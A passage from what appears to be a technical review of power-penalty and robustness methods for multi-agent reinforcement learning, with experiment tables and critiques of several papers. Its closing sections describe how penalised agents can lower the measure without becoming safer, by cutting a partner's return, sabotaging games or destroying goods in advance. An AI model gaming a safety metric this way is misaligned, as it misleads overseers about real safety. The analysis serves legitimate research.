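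| λ | SBPR's standard deviation, as a multiple of the average loss | Visits needed to estimate the average loss to within a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 9,900 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | about 1,000,000 |

At λ = 0.0001, only about one run in 96 would contain any attack if each run lasted 105 steps. The exposed state would then look harmless in most batches of training data and disastrous in an occasional one. For this reason, Li and Dennis expect SBPR to work poorly with very small weights. Such weights are appropriate when a failure is unlikely but would be extremely harmful.

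PRIM has lower noise but requires more simulation. It takes an extra step for every pair of ego agent and co-player, or 90 extra steps for each joint action in a team of ten. SBPR requires no extra steps and never has to compare two actions from the same state. But only the ego agent learns from each run, so a team of ten needs ten runs to give every agent one run's worth of experience.

The algorithms also make different kinds of error. In SBPR, the run continues after an attack, and the ego agent experiences the real consequences. PRIM follows the adversarial branch for only one step and relies on the estimate V_i(s′_adv) for everything after it. If that estimate is wrong, collecting more ordinary runs won't correct it.

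### Making the estimates affordable

Measuring power exactly requires trying each of the co-player's actions and running the simulator to the end after each one. In a kitchen with six actions and runs of 105 steps, that takes more than 300 simulated steps for each step of training. Li and Dennis instead use a value function, which immediately estimates the remaining return and removes the noise of individual runs. That noise is greatest early in training, when policies are erratic.

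Training an adversary avoids the need to search over actions, which is quick with six actions but may be impossible with continuous controls or long messages. The adversary learns to choose the action that minimises r + γV_i(s′), and each episode ends after that one action. Each agent needs an adversarial model of every co-player, so a team of ten needs 90 models.

An adversary rewarded with minus the ego agent's return is hard to train, because its reward depends more on the state it starts in than on what it does. Suppose that in one state the ego agent can expect a return of 100, and the adversary's worst action cuts this to 80. In another state the ego agent can expect 10, and the adversary does no harm. The adversary gets −80 for the harmful action and −10 for the harmless one. Li and Dennis therefore reward it with V_i(s) − r − γV_i(s′), which is 20 for the harmful action and 0 for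 the harmless one. This makes the differences between actions easier to learn, and it doesn't change which action is worst, since V_i(s) is the same for every action in a state.

PRIM calculates power for the agents' sampled actions, not for their full policies. PPO compares actions within a batch, and a penalty calculated from the full policy would be the same for every action in a given state, so the agent couldn't learn from it which of its actions had left it exposed to harm. Using sampled actions also avoids averaging over every combination of actions.

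Sampled actions can overstate power if the program searches for the worst reply to each one. If the agent has hidden its goods on the left, the search finds that a raid on the left takes all 10. The definition gives 5, because the co-player has to choose a side without knowing where the goods are. An adversary that sees only the state, as in PRIM, avoids this error.

The last technique is to start some runs from random states. In a long task such as cooking, where agents are rewarded only after many correct actions, this lets them practise the final stages before they can reach them unaided. It also gives PRIM data on states that only a deviation would produce, which makes the value function more accurate there and helps the agents learn to recover from deviations. The choice of random states matters. For example, if the machine's guard is on at the start of every run, the agents learn nothing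 from the random starts about what happens when it is off.

### How training can understate power

A weak adversary makes dependence look safer than it is. If the values are accurate, the measurement underestimates power whenever the adversary chooses any action other than the worst. If it chooses the worst action half the time and a harmless one otherwise, the measured power is half the true figure, which has the same effect as halving λ in that state. The shortfall can differ between states, so a larger λ won't reliably correct it.

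Defences trained against particular adversaries have this weakness in practice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, tested several such defences on cooperative tasks. The defences worked against the adversaries used in training, but failed when the researchers froze the defending agents' policies and trained a new adversary to exploit them. The same procedure is a good final check on agents trained with SBPR or PRIM.

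An inaccurate value function can cause a larger error. In the earlier example, the production line can still make 36 units in the four hours left, and jamming a machine reduces that output by 27. If the value function was trained only on runs without jams, it may predict 27 more units after a jam, as it would for an ordinary state with three hours left. The estimated power is then 36 − 27 = 9, a third of the correct figure.

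The two errors can reinforce each other. On these estimates, jamming is no worse than stopping for an hour, so the adversary has no reason to learn to jam. If it doesn't jam, SBPR produces no experience of a jam that could correct the value function. Whether or not the adversary jams, PRIM produces that experience only if some runs start with a jammed machine. Value errors can also overstate power, particularly because an adversary that looks for low values will tend to find states whose values are wrongly low.

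To detect these errors, Li and Dennis measure power by exhaustive search, trying all the co-player's actions and playing each resulting run to its end. Measuring a single run of 105 steps with one co-player and six actions takes about 33,000 simulated steps, so they do this only once every several hundred training iterations.

Changing one part of the estimate at a time shows where an error comes from. In the example, suppose the learned adversary stops for an hour half the time and otherwise does nothing harmful.

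| How the action is chosen | How the remaining return is found | Estimated power |
|---|---|---|
| Learned adversary | Value function | 4.5 |
| Search over all actions | Value function | 9 |
| Search over all actions | Runs played to the end | 27 |

The rise from 4.5 to 9 is due to the weak adversary, and the rise from 9 to 27 is due to the value function. A designer who noticed only the first rise might spend a long time improving the adversary and still miss most of the harm.

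The result also depends on which states the designer samples. States from ordinary runs show how exposed the agents are while everything goes well, but not whether they become dependent again after a failure. Li and Dennis make each policy deterministic for this test, so that one run per action is enough. They justify this by noting that their agents' policies become nearly deterministic anyway. But if an agent protects itself by acting unpredictably, making its policy deterministic would remove that protection, so the test couldn't measure it.

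### Limiting reactions to other agents

Some methods try to make agents robust without estimating what any particular deviation would cost. Li and colleagues penalise the mutual information between what agents have observed and what they do. Their method, MIR3, gives the team the reward

r_t − λI(h_t; a_t)

where h_t is the agents' history of observations and actions, and a_t is their current joint action. If one agent malfunctions, its teammates see the results, and the error enters their histories. Agents whose actions depend less on their histories are less likely to follow it into a mistake. A neural network estimates an upper bound on the mutual information from ordinary runs, and training needs no adversary. Social influence, which Jaques and colleagues rewarded to improve coordination, is a closely related quantity with the opposite sign.

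Li and colleagues prove that the penalised reward is a lower bound, up to a constant, on a combination of normal performance and worst-case performance, averaged over which agents turn hostile. The proof assumes that training data cover all possible histories evenly. They concede that this may not hold in practice, and it doesn't hold in their own tests. The proof also drops the rewards that the team earns under attack, so the bound is valid only if those rewards aren't negative. That excludes tasks in which an attack causes a large loss. A bound of this kind can also rise without any improvement in the worst case.

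The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. The researchers trained teams for six battles in the video game StarCraft II and for tasks with simulated quadrotor drones, then trained a worst-case adversary to control one or two members. They gave each StarCraft team extra agents because one hostile agent made the original tasks unwinnable. Teams trained with MIR3 performed better under attack than teams trained with adversaries, and equally well when there was no attack.

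Policies trained in simulation were also transferred to ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place while one of them worked against the rest. Over ten runs, MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the best alternative. MIR3 took 3% to 55% longer to train than a method with no defence, and methods that prepared for explicit threats took 21% to 149% longer than MIR3.

The penalty weight, λ, had to be chosen carefully. In one StarCraft task, MIR3 worked best at λ = 0.0005, and above that value both ordinary and robust performance collapsed because the agents could no longer use what they observed. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that training against a worst-case adversary may work better when there are only one or a few threats to prepare for. The comparisons don't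 include SBPR or PRIM.

Reacting less to other agents differs from depending on them less, just as influence differs from power. When a worker notices that a neighbour has failed and moves to a private bench, the power penalty rewards the precaution, but the mutual-information penalty discourages it because it is a reaction to what has happened. MIR3 is better suited to teams that fail because their members overreact, as the undefended StarCraft agents did when they followed a hostile teammate's movements instead of attacking the enemy.

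Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, propose a more selective way to reduce sensitivity. An agent's Jacobian, J, is the matrix of derivatives that describes how its action changes when its observation of the state changes slightly. A common way to stabilise training is to limit the size of J for every observation and in every direction, but this also suppresses useful reactions. Their method instead looks for a harmful change to the observation in K small steps and penalises sensitivity only along the directions of those steps:

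(1/K) Σ_t ‖J(s + δ_t)u_t‖²

Here δ_t is the change reached after t steps, and u_t is the direction in which the harm grows fastest. The training objective adds λ times the penalty to the loss under the worst change found.

Mumcu and Yilmaz prove that every policy that satisfies the overall limit also satisfies a limit of the same size along these directions. If the harmful directions cover only part of the space, the directional limit also allows some policies that the overall limit excludes. The best ordinary performance under the directional limit is therefore at least as good as under the overall limit. They also prove that, with a smooth enough policy and loss and a small enough step size, the search for a harmful change makes steady progress and doesn't oscillate.

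These results concern which policies are available and how the search behaves, not how much a trained agent would lose in an attack. They also assume that the directional limit holds, but a penalty only encourages it. Mumcu and Yilmaz report no experiments. They expect the benefit to be negligible in simple environments, where the overall limit has little downside, and they warn that the method could need a lot of memory in large models.

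Another difference is that their adversary alters what the agent observes, within a small range, and leaves the other agents' actions unchanged. This could represent a sudden spike in demand for a shared resource, but not a worker who abandons the line.

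## What the experiments found

Li and Dennis began with two games in which they could calculate the best action exactly, Coin Division and the six-action version of Attack-Defense. SBPR, which trains agents on runs that contain attacks, and PRIM, which subtracts an estimated penalty at every step, both found that action at every weight Li and Dennis sampled between 0 and 1. The agent under study makes only one decision in each game, so they used a simulated kitchen to test longer tasks. Their kitchen results, from 2023, are the earliest for the method.

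### A kitchen with a shared pot

The kitchen comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks move around a grid making soups. For each soup, a cook carries three ingredients to a pot one at a time, starts the cooking, fetches a plate and delivers the soup. Once an ingredient is in a pot, neither cook can take it out.

In the layout that Li and Dennis designed, one cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a pot in the middle of the room. Each also has a private pot that is farther away and that the other cook can't reach. Every soup earns the team 20 points, and a run lasts 105 steps.

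The cooks can make 7 soups by running an assembly line at the shared pot, 8 if each uses a private pot, and 9 if one uses the shared pot and the other a private one. The third arrangement makes the most soup, but it puts the shared pot's soup at risk because the other cook passes that pot while carrying an ingredient to its own pot and could ruin the soup with one wrong move.

The assembly line in this experiment is the least productive option, unlike the one in the example that motivates the penalty. So the experiment tests whether agents will give up a convenient shared tool, but it doesn't test whether they will give up specialised work.

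Li and Dennis set λ to 0.25 and ran each version five times. The table gives averages and standard deviations over those trials.

| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 ± 0.2 | 217.1 ± 47.9 | 203.8 ± 26.1 |
| SBPR | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 118.4 ± 40.3 | 71.1 ± 13.8 |
| PRIM | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 9.2 | 76.6 ± 18.6 |
| PRIM without normalising the adversary's reward | 94.3 ± 0.1 | 80.8 ± 14.5 | 59.1 ± 17.2 |
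| PRIM with a full search instead of a learned adversary | 94.5 ± 0.2 | 93.6 ± 20.3 | 97.4 ± 27.1 |
| PRIM with full simulated runs instead of a value function | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

PRIM reduced the power over each agent by about 60% and the team's reward by 10%. Nine soups would be worth 180 points without discounting, so the rewards in the table are evidently discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, nine evenly spaced soups would be worth about 105 points and eight would be worth about 92. The figures therefore fit a team that stopped using the shared pot and made one fewer soup.

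The size of that loss depends on the layout. If the private pots had been so far away that the cooks could make only four soups with them, the same protection would have reduced output by more than half. By the measured values for agent 0, the safer policy scores higher once the weight λ is above 10.5/131.1, or about 0.08. Li and Dennis report this kitchen only at 0.25, about three times that, so their results don't show how the agents behave when the two policies score nearly the same.

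They conclude that PRIM did better than SBPR for agent 0, and they attribute this to PRIM's less noisy training data. The average power over agent 0 was 32.4 lower under PRIM, but five trials are few for such a comparison, and the standard deviation between trials under SBPR was 40.3. For agent 1, the average was slightly lower under SBPR.

The next rows of the table come from removing parts of PRIM one at a time. Searching all six actions instead of using the learned adversary made little difference to the penalised score, as Li and Dennis expected, because the adversary is there only to save computation. Leaving the adversary's reward unnormalised didn't lower the score either, although the adversary then learned poorly and didn't reliably add a wrong ingredient when doing so would ruin the soup. Perhaps the score didn't fall because the weight was about three times as large as necessary,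 so even an adversary that often missed the worst action would have made the shared pot unattractive.

The version without a value function earned no task reward. Li and Dennis attribute this to slow training, since it completed only 2 million steps in the time they allowed every version. Its power was also zero, because a team that makes no soup has nothing to lose, so a low power figure means little without the task reward.

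Li and Dennis calculated the power figures by exhaustive search, so errors in the learned adversary don't affect them. But the search covers only the same one-step deviation that the agents trained against, so it doesn't show how the team would cope with a cook who keeps misbehaving. The experiment compares the penalty only with training on task reward, so it also can't show whether the penalty works better than other ways of making a team robust.

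### When the wrong ingredient explodes

Li and Dennis thought the penalty might be more useful when the possible loss was much larger than a spoiled soup. They turned the kitchen into a laboratory, replacing the ingredients with chemicals and the pots with test tubes. Mixing the two chemicals causes an explosion that subtracts 100,000 points. They lowered λ to 0.0001, so each step at which the co-player could cause an explosion adds about 10 points to the penalty, half the value of a soup.

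| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 ± 0.4 | 139,950 ± 171,647 | 242,364 ± 182,484 |
| SBPR | 105.0 ± 0.0 | 297,351 ± 148,585 | 78,370 ± 156,414 |
| SBPR with an adversary that always interacts | 65.5 ± 16.2 | 174.0 ± 176.0 | 217.8 ± 212.6 |
| PRIM | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 138.4 ± 2.7 | 132.3 ± 40.5 |

These figures also come from five trials, except those in the third row, which come from three. PRIM again earned about a tenth less reward, but it avoided exposure to the explosion. Its remaining power is higher than in the ordinary kitchen, which makes sense because such a small weight gives agents almost no reason to reduce everyday losses.

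The spreads in the first two rows are large because either cook may take the shared pot, and the one that takes it is exposed. Adding the two agents' averages removes this effect. The total is about 382,000 for the unpenalised team and 376,000 for SBPR, so SBPR made almost no difference. Its figures are what one would expect if agent 0 was exposed in four trials, with a power of about 370,000 over it, and agent 1 in the fifth, with about 390,000. If so, SBPR left one cook exposed every time. (Both values are well above the cost of a single explosion, probably because the measure counts the same danger at several steps.)

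Li and Dennis write that SBPR performed better than they expected at such a small weight, but it needed a lot of tuning. Depending on the settings, the agents either ignored power or settled on the assembly line, which avoids the explosion but earns less reward than PRIM's solution. The agents in the table seem to have ignored power, since their reward of 105.0 is the same as the unpenalised team's.

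SBPR also depended on its adversary being incompetent early in training, which gave the agents time to learn the task before explosions became frequent. When Li and Dennis replaced this adversary with one that always interacted with whatever was in front of it, the agents avoided catastrophic exposure but lost more than a third of their reward.

In both versions of the kitchen, the exposed cook receives the penalty and can avoid it by moving to its own pot. The experiments therefore don't cover the harder case in which only the co-player can remove the danger, such as the locked cabinet described earlier.

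### Power through messages

Piazza, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization*, extend the penalty to what agents tell one another. They revised the work in May 2025, adding an experiment and the name "communicative power regularisation", or CPR. Communicative power is the ego agent's expected loss if a co-player both acts and communicates in the most harmful way:

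Q_i(s, m_j, a_j) − min over m′_j, a′_j of Q_i(s, m′_j, a′_j)

Here Q_i is the ego agent's expected return, m_j and a_j are the co-player's usual message and action, and m′_j and a′_j are the alternatives. The printed formula takes the minimum over actions only, but the text also describes an adversarial message. With several co-players, the penalty uses the largest value instead of the mean.

Piazza and colleagues also describe communicative power as the sum of power through actions and power through messages. This is true only if power through messages means the power that remains after subtracting power through actions. Suppose a wrong move and a false message would each destroy the same goods, worth 10. Measured separately, the two powers add up to 20, but the ego agent can lose at most 10. A designer who penalises them separately would therefore count the same loss twice.

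In **Grid Coverage**, the first of the three environments, a team explores a map of 24 by 24 cells and earns a point for each new cell. Agents see only their surroundings and share information with others within range. Hostile agents also share information, but try to mislead the rest. The table shows the cooperative agents' average score over 100 trials, with λ at 0.3.

| Hostile agents | Cooperative agents | Score with CPR | Score without CPR |
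|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 257.74 ± 45.93 | 218.82 ± 66.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 204.92 ± 59.84 | 93.56 ± 77.53 |
| 3 | 3 | 188.85 ± 88.50 | 33.53 ± 39.69 |
| 6 | 30 | 294.65 ± 31.21 | 285.40 ± 43.90 |
| 4 | 8 | 242.25 ± 53.18 | 116.27 ± 83.21 |
| 8 | 16 | 262.29 ± 46.94 | 134.22 ± 86.52 |
| 12 | 24 | 273.94 ± 39.33 | 142.86 ± 89.00 |
| 18 | 18 | 232.66 ± 77.85 | 61.89 ± 64.19 |

The benefit grows with the share of hostile agents, from 18% with one in six to 463% with three in six. Piazza and colleagues trained only the teams of six. For the other rows, they put the same policies into larger teams without further training, and most of the advantage remained. With 6 hostile agents among 36, the difference is 3%, which is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

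These are the strongest results for any version of the penalty, but two comparisons are missing. The table has no row without hostile agents, so it doesn't show how much CPR lowers the performance of a team whose members are all honest. There is also no team trained on the same adversarial messages without the penalty, so practice with false messages could account for some of the improvement. The spreads describe variation between test runs. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how reliably training produces such policies.

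An agent could reduce communicative power by ignoring all messages. To check for this, Piazza and colleagues switched off communication for five cooperative agents trained with CPR. Over 100 trials, the agents scored higher with communication than without, so they were still using it. Piazza and colleagues didn't run the same test on the unpenalised agents, so the result doesn't show how much less the CPR agents depended on messages.

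In **Predator-Prey**, three predators with limited sight have 20 steps to find one prey on a five-by-five grid. Predators trained without the penalty always succeeded when they could communicate, but their success rate fell to 84% when they couldn't. With CPR at λ = 0.25, the rate stayed at 100% even without communication. This is good evidence that the penalised predators didn't need to communicate, at least on a grid this small.

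Piazza and colleagues also report a competitive test, in which the ordinary predators never succeeded and the CPR predators always did. This result is hard to interpret because the setting changes how reward depends on the number of predators that reach the prey, and changing the reward doesn't alter how trained policies behave. Something else must have differed, such as the other agents' behaviour or the definition of success, but they don't explain what.

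### The two doors

The third environment, Red-Door-Blue-Door, isolates the decision to trust a message. A red agent can open the red door or wait, and a blue agent can open either door or wait. The team succeeds if the red door opens no later than the blue one. At the start, a separate communication agent, which knows whether the red agent is cooperative or hostile, sends the blue agent a one-bit message about the red agent's type.

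The reward is 1/(t − 1) if the doors are open at step t, since the first step is reserved for the message. A blue agent that trusts its partner opens the blue door immediately and gets 1 if the red agent opens the red door. A cautious blue agent opens the red door itself and then the blue one. This takes one more step and halves the reward, but it works whatever the red agent does.

Here Piazza and colleagues use the simpler penalty described earlier, which adds λ times the worst-case immediate reward. In a one-step game, this is equivalent to a gap penalty of weight λ/(1 + λ). If trusting a hostile partner leads to failure and a reward of −1, trust scores 1 − λ and caution scores 0.5 + 0.5λ, so caution scores higher when λ is above 1/3. The experiment used λ = 0.75, so the penalty clearly favored caution by the blue agent.

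The formula as printed keeps the blue agent's action the same when the message changes. This is a problem because false messages do harm by changing what their recipient does, and the reward depends on the doors, not on the message. A program that followed the formula literally would penalise the red agent's possible hostile action but ignore the message. To measure power through the message, the program would have to let the blue agent choose again after receiving a false message.

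| Run | Setting, as the paper labels it | Blue reward | Red reward | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, no penalty | Cooperative | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| Training, no penalty, honest messages | Competitive | 0.475 | −0.475 | 3.01 |
| Training, no penalty, adversarial messages | Competitive | 0.499 | −0.499 | 3.000 |
| Training, CPR | Cooperative | 0.464 | −0.464 | 3.000 |
| Test, no penalty, adversarial messages | Competitive | 0.368 | −0.368 | 3.64 |
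| Test, CPR, adversarial messages | Competitive | 0.497 | −0.497 | 3.016 |

In the test with adversarial messages, the CPR agent did better than the agent without the penalty and almost as well as one that had trained against such messages. A blue agent with a hostile partner can get at most 0.5, because it has to open both doors itself. The unpenalised agent got 0.368, so the false messages account for a drop of about a quarter from roughly 0.5. Piazza and colleagues compare 0.368 with the 1.000 the agent earned in cooperative training and describe its performance as collapsing, but the rest of that drop comes from having a hostile partner.

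It is less clear how much the penalty reduces blue's reward. Blue's training reward fell from 1.000 without CPR to 0.464 with it. The paper labels both rows cooperative, which should mean that blue and red receive equal rewards. But in the CPR row, red's reward is the exact negative of blue's, which is how the paper defines the competitive setting.

The 2024 version suggests a possible explanation: in cooperative settings, Piazza and colleagues write, the communication agent reports the red agent's status whether or not the red agent is hostile. If the label refers to the communication agent, then the red agent was hostile during CPR training, and the fair comparison is with the 0.475 that an unpenalised agent earned against a hostile partner with honest messages. The penalty would then have reduced the reward by about 0.01. If the label refers to the red agent, its reward has the wrong sign,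 and the penalty reduced the reward by more than half.

This also affects the claim that CPR produces robust behaviour from cooperative training alone. A blue agent that had faced a hostile partner in training would have learned to open both doors without any penalty, as the other competitive rows show.

### What the tests leave out

Li and Dennis tested only teams with a shared reward, not general-sum games, in which agents' rewards can differ. The competitive tests of CPR partly fill this gap, though in the door game the two agents' interests are exactly opposed. Neither group has tested the common case between these extremes, where agents share some interests and conflict over others.

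Neither group has trained agents against deviations that last several steps. The hostile agents in Grid Coverage do communicate throughout each run, so that experiment is some evidence that protection can carry over to lasting attacks through messages. It isn't evidence about lasting sabotage through actions. Piazza and colleagues add that training against coalitions could take a lot of computation.

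The original method hasn't been tested on large teams either. Li and Dennis's kitchens have two agents, and Coin Division has four. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies large teams and relates an agent's vulnerability to the difference between its cooperative and worst-case values. It uses this to find the agents whose failure would do the most damage, but doesn't train the team to reduce the difference. Even finding the worst group of agents is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

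No published experiment appears to have trained language-model agents with a power penalty. The closest work measures or limits something other than an agent's ability to harm a teammate. For example, *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) regulates an agent's power with a filter that removes dangerous tools, but power here means the set of actions open to that agent.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) is mathematically closer. It measures how much an agent helped by taking the team's reward and subtracting the reward the team would get without that agent's contribution. Because the subtracted reward doesn't depend on what the agent does, subtracting it makes training less noisy without giving the agent a reason to become less critical to the team.

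Other training methods teach models to deal with unreliable or selfish partners. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) trains them to tell which peers are reliable, and notes that most reinforcement learning for language models overlooks the possibility of unreliable peers. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made agents opportunistic in games where private and collective interests conflict. An algorithm that accounts for how the other player learns gave higher collective payoffs in three two-player games, and greedy opponents couldn't easily exploit the agents it trained. The power penalty hasn't been tested in general-sum games like these.

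Training for correct answers alone may even make models more vulnerable to their peers. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built quizzes in which a model sees other agents' answers, some chosen to support its own first answer and some to contradict it. They measured how much its accuracy changed compared with answering alone. Reinforcement learning with peers' answers in view gave the best overall performance, but it left the models less robust to social influence than they had been before training. (The paper's introduction is more favourable and describes robustness as maintained.)

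That change in accuracy could be the basis of a penalty, but it would need adjusting because Song and colleagues mix helpful and harmful peers, so gains from good advice can offset losses from bad advice. A power penalty would instead compare the model's usual accuracy with its accuracy after the most damaging answers its peers could give.

Any such penalty would also have to compete with fixes that require no retraining. In the experiments with faulty language-model agents described earlier, Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector to review and correct them. In the two more vulnerable systems, this combination recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to the faulty agent.

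## How agents can lower the measure without becoming safer

Measured power is the difference between an agent's normal return and its return under attack, so it can fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose an agent normally gets 10 and would get 2 if its co-player attacked, a gap of 8. Protection that raises the return under attack to 7 cuts the gap to 3. A fall in the normal return from 10 to 5 produces the same gap and the same penalty, but the agent would still get only 2 if attacked.

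### Lowering the normal return

Under Li and Dennis's objective, an agent can gain by lowering its own return if the penalty weight λ is above 1, or if the penalty counts the same possible loss many times over a long run. With smaller weights, the agent loses more task reward than it avoids in penalties.

The incentive is much stronger if the designer penalizes the co-player for its power and the two agents have separate rewards. Suppose agent i gets a reward of 10 a day from a machine that agent j can switch off, so j's power is 10. If j allows i less time on the machine, so that i gets only 4, j's power falls to 4. This reduces j's penalty by 6λ a day without reducing its own reward. Agent i loses 6 every day and still gets nothing if j switches the machine off. If j never lets i use the machine, j's power is zero, as in any game where all of one player's actions are equally bad for the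 other.

A designer can detect this by recording i's normal and worst-case returns separately. If j's power falls but the worst-case return doesn't rise, i is no safer. One remedy is to penalise j for any shortfall of the worst-case return from a fixed target. With a target of 10 and a worst-case return of 0, the penalty is 10λ whether i normally earns 10 or 4, and it falls only if i can count on some time on the machine. But the target has to be a return that i could reach. If no arrangement can guarantee i more than 6, j's penalty includes at least 4λ for a shortfall it can't prevent.

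### Why adversaries ruin cooperative games

Self-sabotage is a familiar problem in training with adversaries. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains why it occurs and proposes a remedy. The paper calls an objective adversarial if it rewards one agent for lowering another's return. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this is ordinary self-interest, and the attacks teach the victim to play better. In a cooperative game, the adversary shares the victim's reward, so the surest way to lower that reward is to sabotage the game for both agents.

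In one example, the victim chooses A or B. Its partner has one action that goes well with A, another that goes well with B, and a third, E, that gives both players −1 whatever the victim does. An adversarial partner always chooses E, so the victim learns nothing about adapting to a partner.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational:

max over π_i of O_i(π_1, …, π_m), subject to π_i ∈ BR(π′_−i) for some π′_−i

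Here O_i is the adversarial objective for agent i, and BR(π′_−i) is the set of best responses to the co-players' policies π′_−i. An agent may play badly with its current partner, as long as its policy would be a best response to some other partner. This constraint rules out E. If the victim plays A, the adversary can still choose the action that goes well with B, which teaches the victim to play B more often. In the only equilibrium, the victim plays each action half the time, which guarantees the victim an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

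In another of their games, an adversarial objective can lead agents to give up reward even with their own partners. Both players receive the payoff in the cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Adversarial diversity is a method for finding different ways to play a game. It trains pairs of agents to do well with their own partners and badly with members of other pairs. If one pair plays A and C and the other plays B and E, each pair scores 1, and both score 0 if they swap partners. If the first pair switches from C to D, its score falls to 0.9, but the agent that plays D scores −1 with a partner who plays B. Lauffer and colleagues give swapped pairs a weight of 0.25 in their experiments, and with that weight the switch raises the objective from 2 to 2.15. The rationality condition excludes D because it is worse than C whether the partner plays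 A or B, so it is never a best response.

### Rational Policy Gradient

The condition is hard to write directly into a training objective, so the algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), splits the task between two kinds of agent. A base agent is one whose policy would otherwise be adversarial, and it trains with a partner called a manipulator. The base agent tries only to maximise its own reward with the manipulator, and this restriction is meant to keep it rational. The manipulator pursues the adversarial objective, but can do so only by influencing what the base agent learns.

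1. Copy the base agents, and let each copy take one or more learning steps with its manipulator.
2. Let the updated copies play together in the original game, and score them on the adversarial objective.
3. Calculate how a small change to each manipulator would have altered what the copies learned, and so altered the score. Adjust the manipulators to improve it.
4. Let each real base agent take one ordinary learning step with its manipulator.

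The designer discards the manipulators after training. Base agents also train with the partners they will meet in the original game, at a weight of 0.05 to 0.2. Otherwise, a manipulator could make them fail just by keeping them away from the situations they will face later. If the weight is too large, the manipulators lose their influence.

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, the cooking game that Li and Dennis also used. Using a small kitchen layout, they compared three ways of training pairs of agents to play differently, including CoMeDi, an earlier method designed to prevent sabotage.

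| Method | Reward with own partner | Reward with another pair's member |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

The scores in the first two rows are low because the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish any dishes, not because their cooking styles were incompatible. With RPG, the agents worked well with every partner, which suggests that this kitchen has few truly different styles.

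In a second experiment, Lauffer and colleagues gave agents an obvious means of sabotage. To a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour, they added a corner square that took 0.1 off each player's score for every step either player spent on it. CoMeDi's agents learned to stand there when paired with a stranger, while RPG's agents avoided it. A designer could add a similar square to any training environment as a test, because an agent has no reason to use it except to lower somebody's return.

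RPG can also find weaknesses in a finished policy. One cook scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the partner that RPG found. The cook relied on both players moving clockwise around the kitchen, but the partner moved anticlockwise. Moving anticlockwise would work with a cook that did the same, so the first cook could learn to handle such a partner.

The next table comes from a version of the coin game in which players can't see each other's position. The last three columns give each trained policy's average reward against a new adversary. The ordinary adversary minimises that reward. The first rational adversary does the same under the rationality condition. The second looks for behaviour that another agent could handle well but the tested policy can't.

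| Training method | Reward at end of training | Ordinary adversary | First rational adversary | Second rational adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret training | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Regret training with RPG | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
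| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The ordinary adversary collects no coins, so every policy scores zero and the test can't distinguish between them. Testing with the second rational adversary reveals a large difference between self-play and regret training with RPG, but testing with the first doesn't, and self-play even scores higher there. Avoiding sabotage isn't enough to make a policy robust, since adversarial diversity with RPG scores only 0.25 in the hardest test.

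In this method, adversarial diversity roughly doubled training time, and the manipulators then about tripled that. The calculation in step 3 is noisy and needs large batches of data. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that the base agents end up with rational policies.

### How far the remedy fits a power penalty

Li and Dennis also train adversaries, but only to find the worst single action, and the adversaries are not part of the final team. Here the designer wants to measure sabotage. A cook who drops a tomato into a pot of onions acts against the shared reward. An adversary limited to sensible cooking might never do this, but a broken gripper or an intruder could. The rationality condition is therefore suited to preparing for unfamiliar, well-meaning partners, but it would weaken a penalty meant to cover faults and attacks.

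RPG is more relevant when the agents being trained have an incentive to lower a return, as they do when λ is too large. Even then, the condition doesn't always help. In the six-action Attack-Defense game, a λ above 1 makes an agent prefer E to D, although E's payoff is never higher than D's and is usually lower. But when the co-player attacks, E and D have the same payoff and no other action has a higher one, so E is a best response to an attacker and meets the condition.

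The condition can be even weaker in longer games. If some partner could block the only plate dispenser for the whole game, every policy would earn nothing with that partner and would therefore count as a best response. The algorithm may do better than the condition here, because a base agent learns nothing from a partner with whom all its actions are equally bad. For a power penalty, keeping λ within its limit is an easier and more reliable first step.

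### Doing the damage in advance

An agent penalized for the harm it could do later can reduce the penalty by doing the harm now. Suppose agent i holds goods worth 10, and agent j could take goods worth 8. The penalty on j is 8λ at every step while those goods are within reach. If j destroys them, i has 2 left, so the penalty at any later step is at most 2λ.

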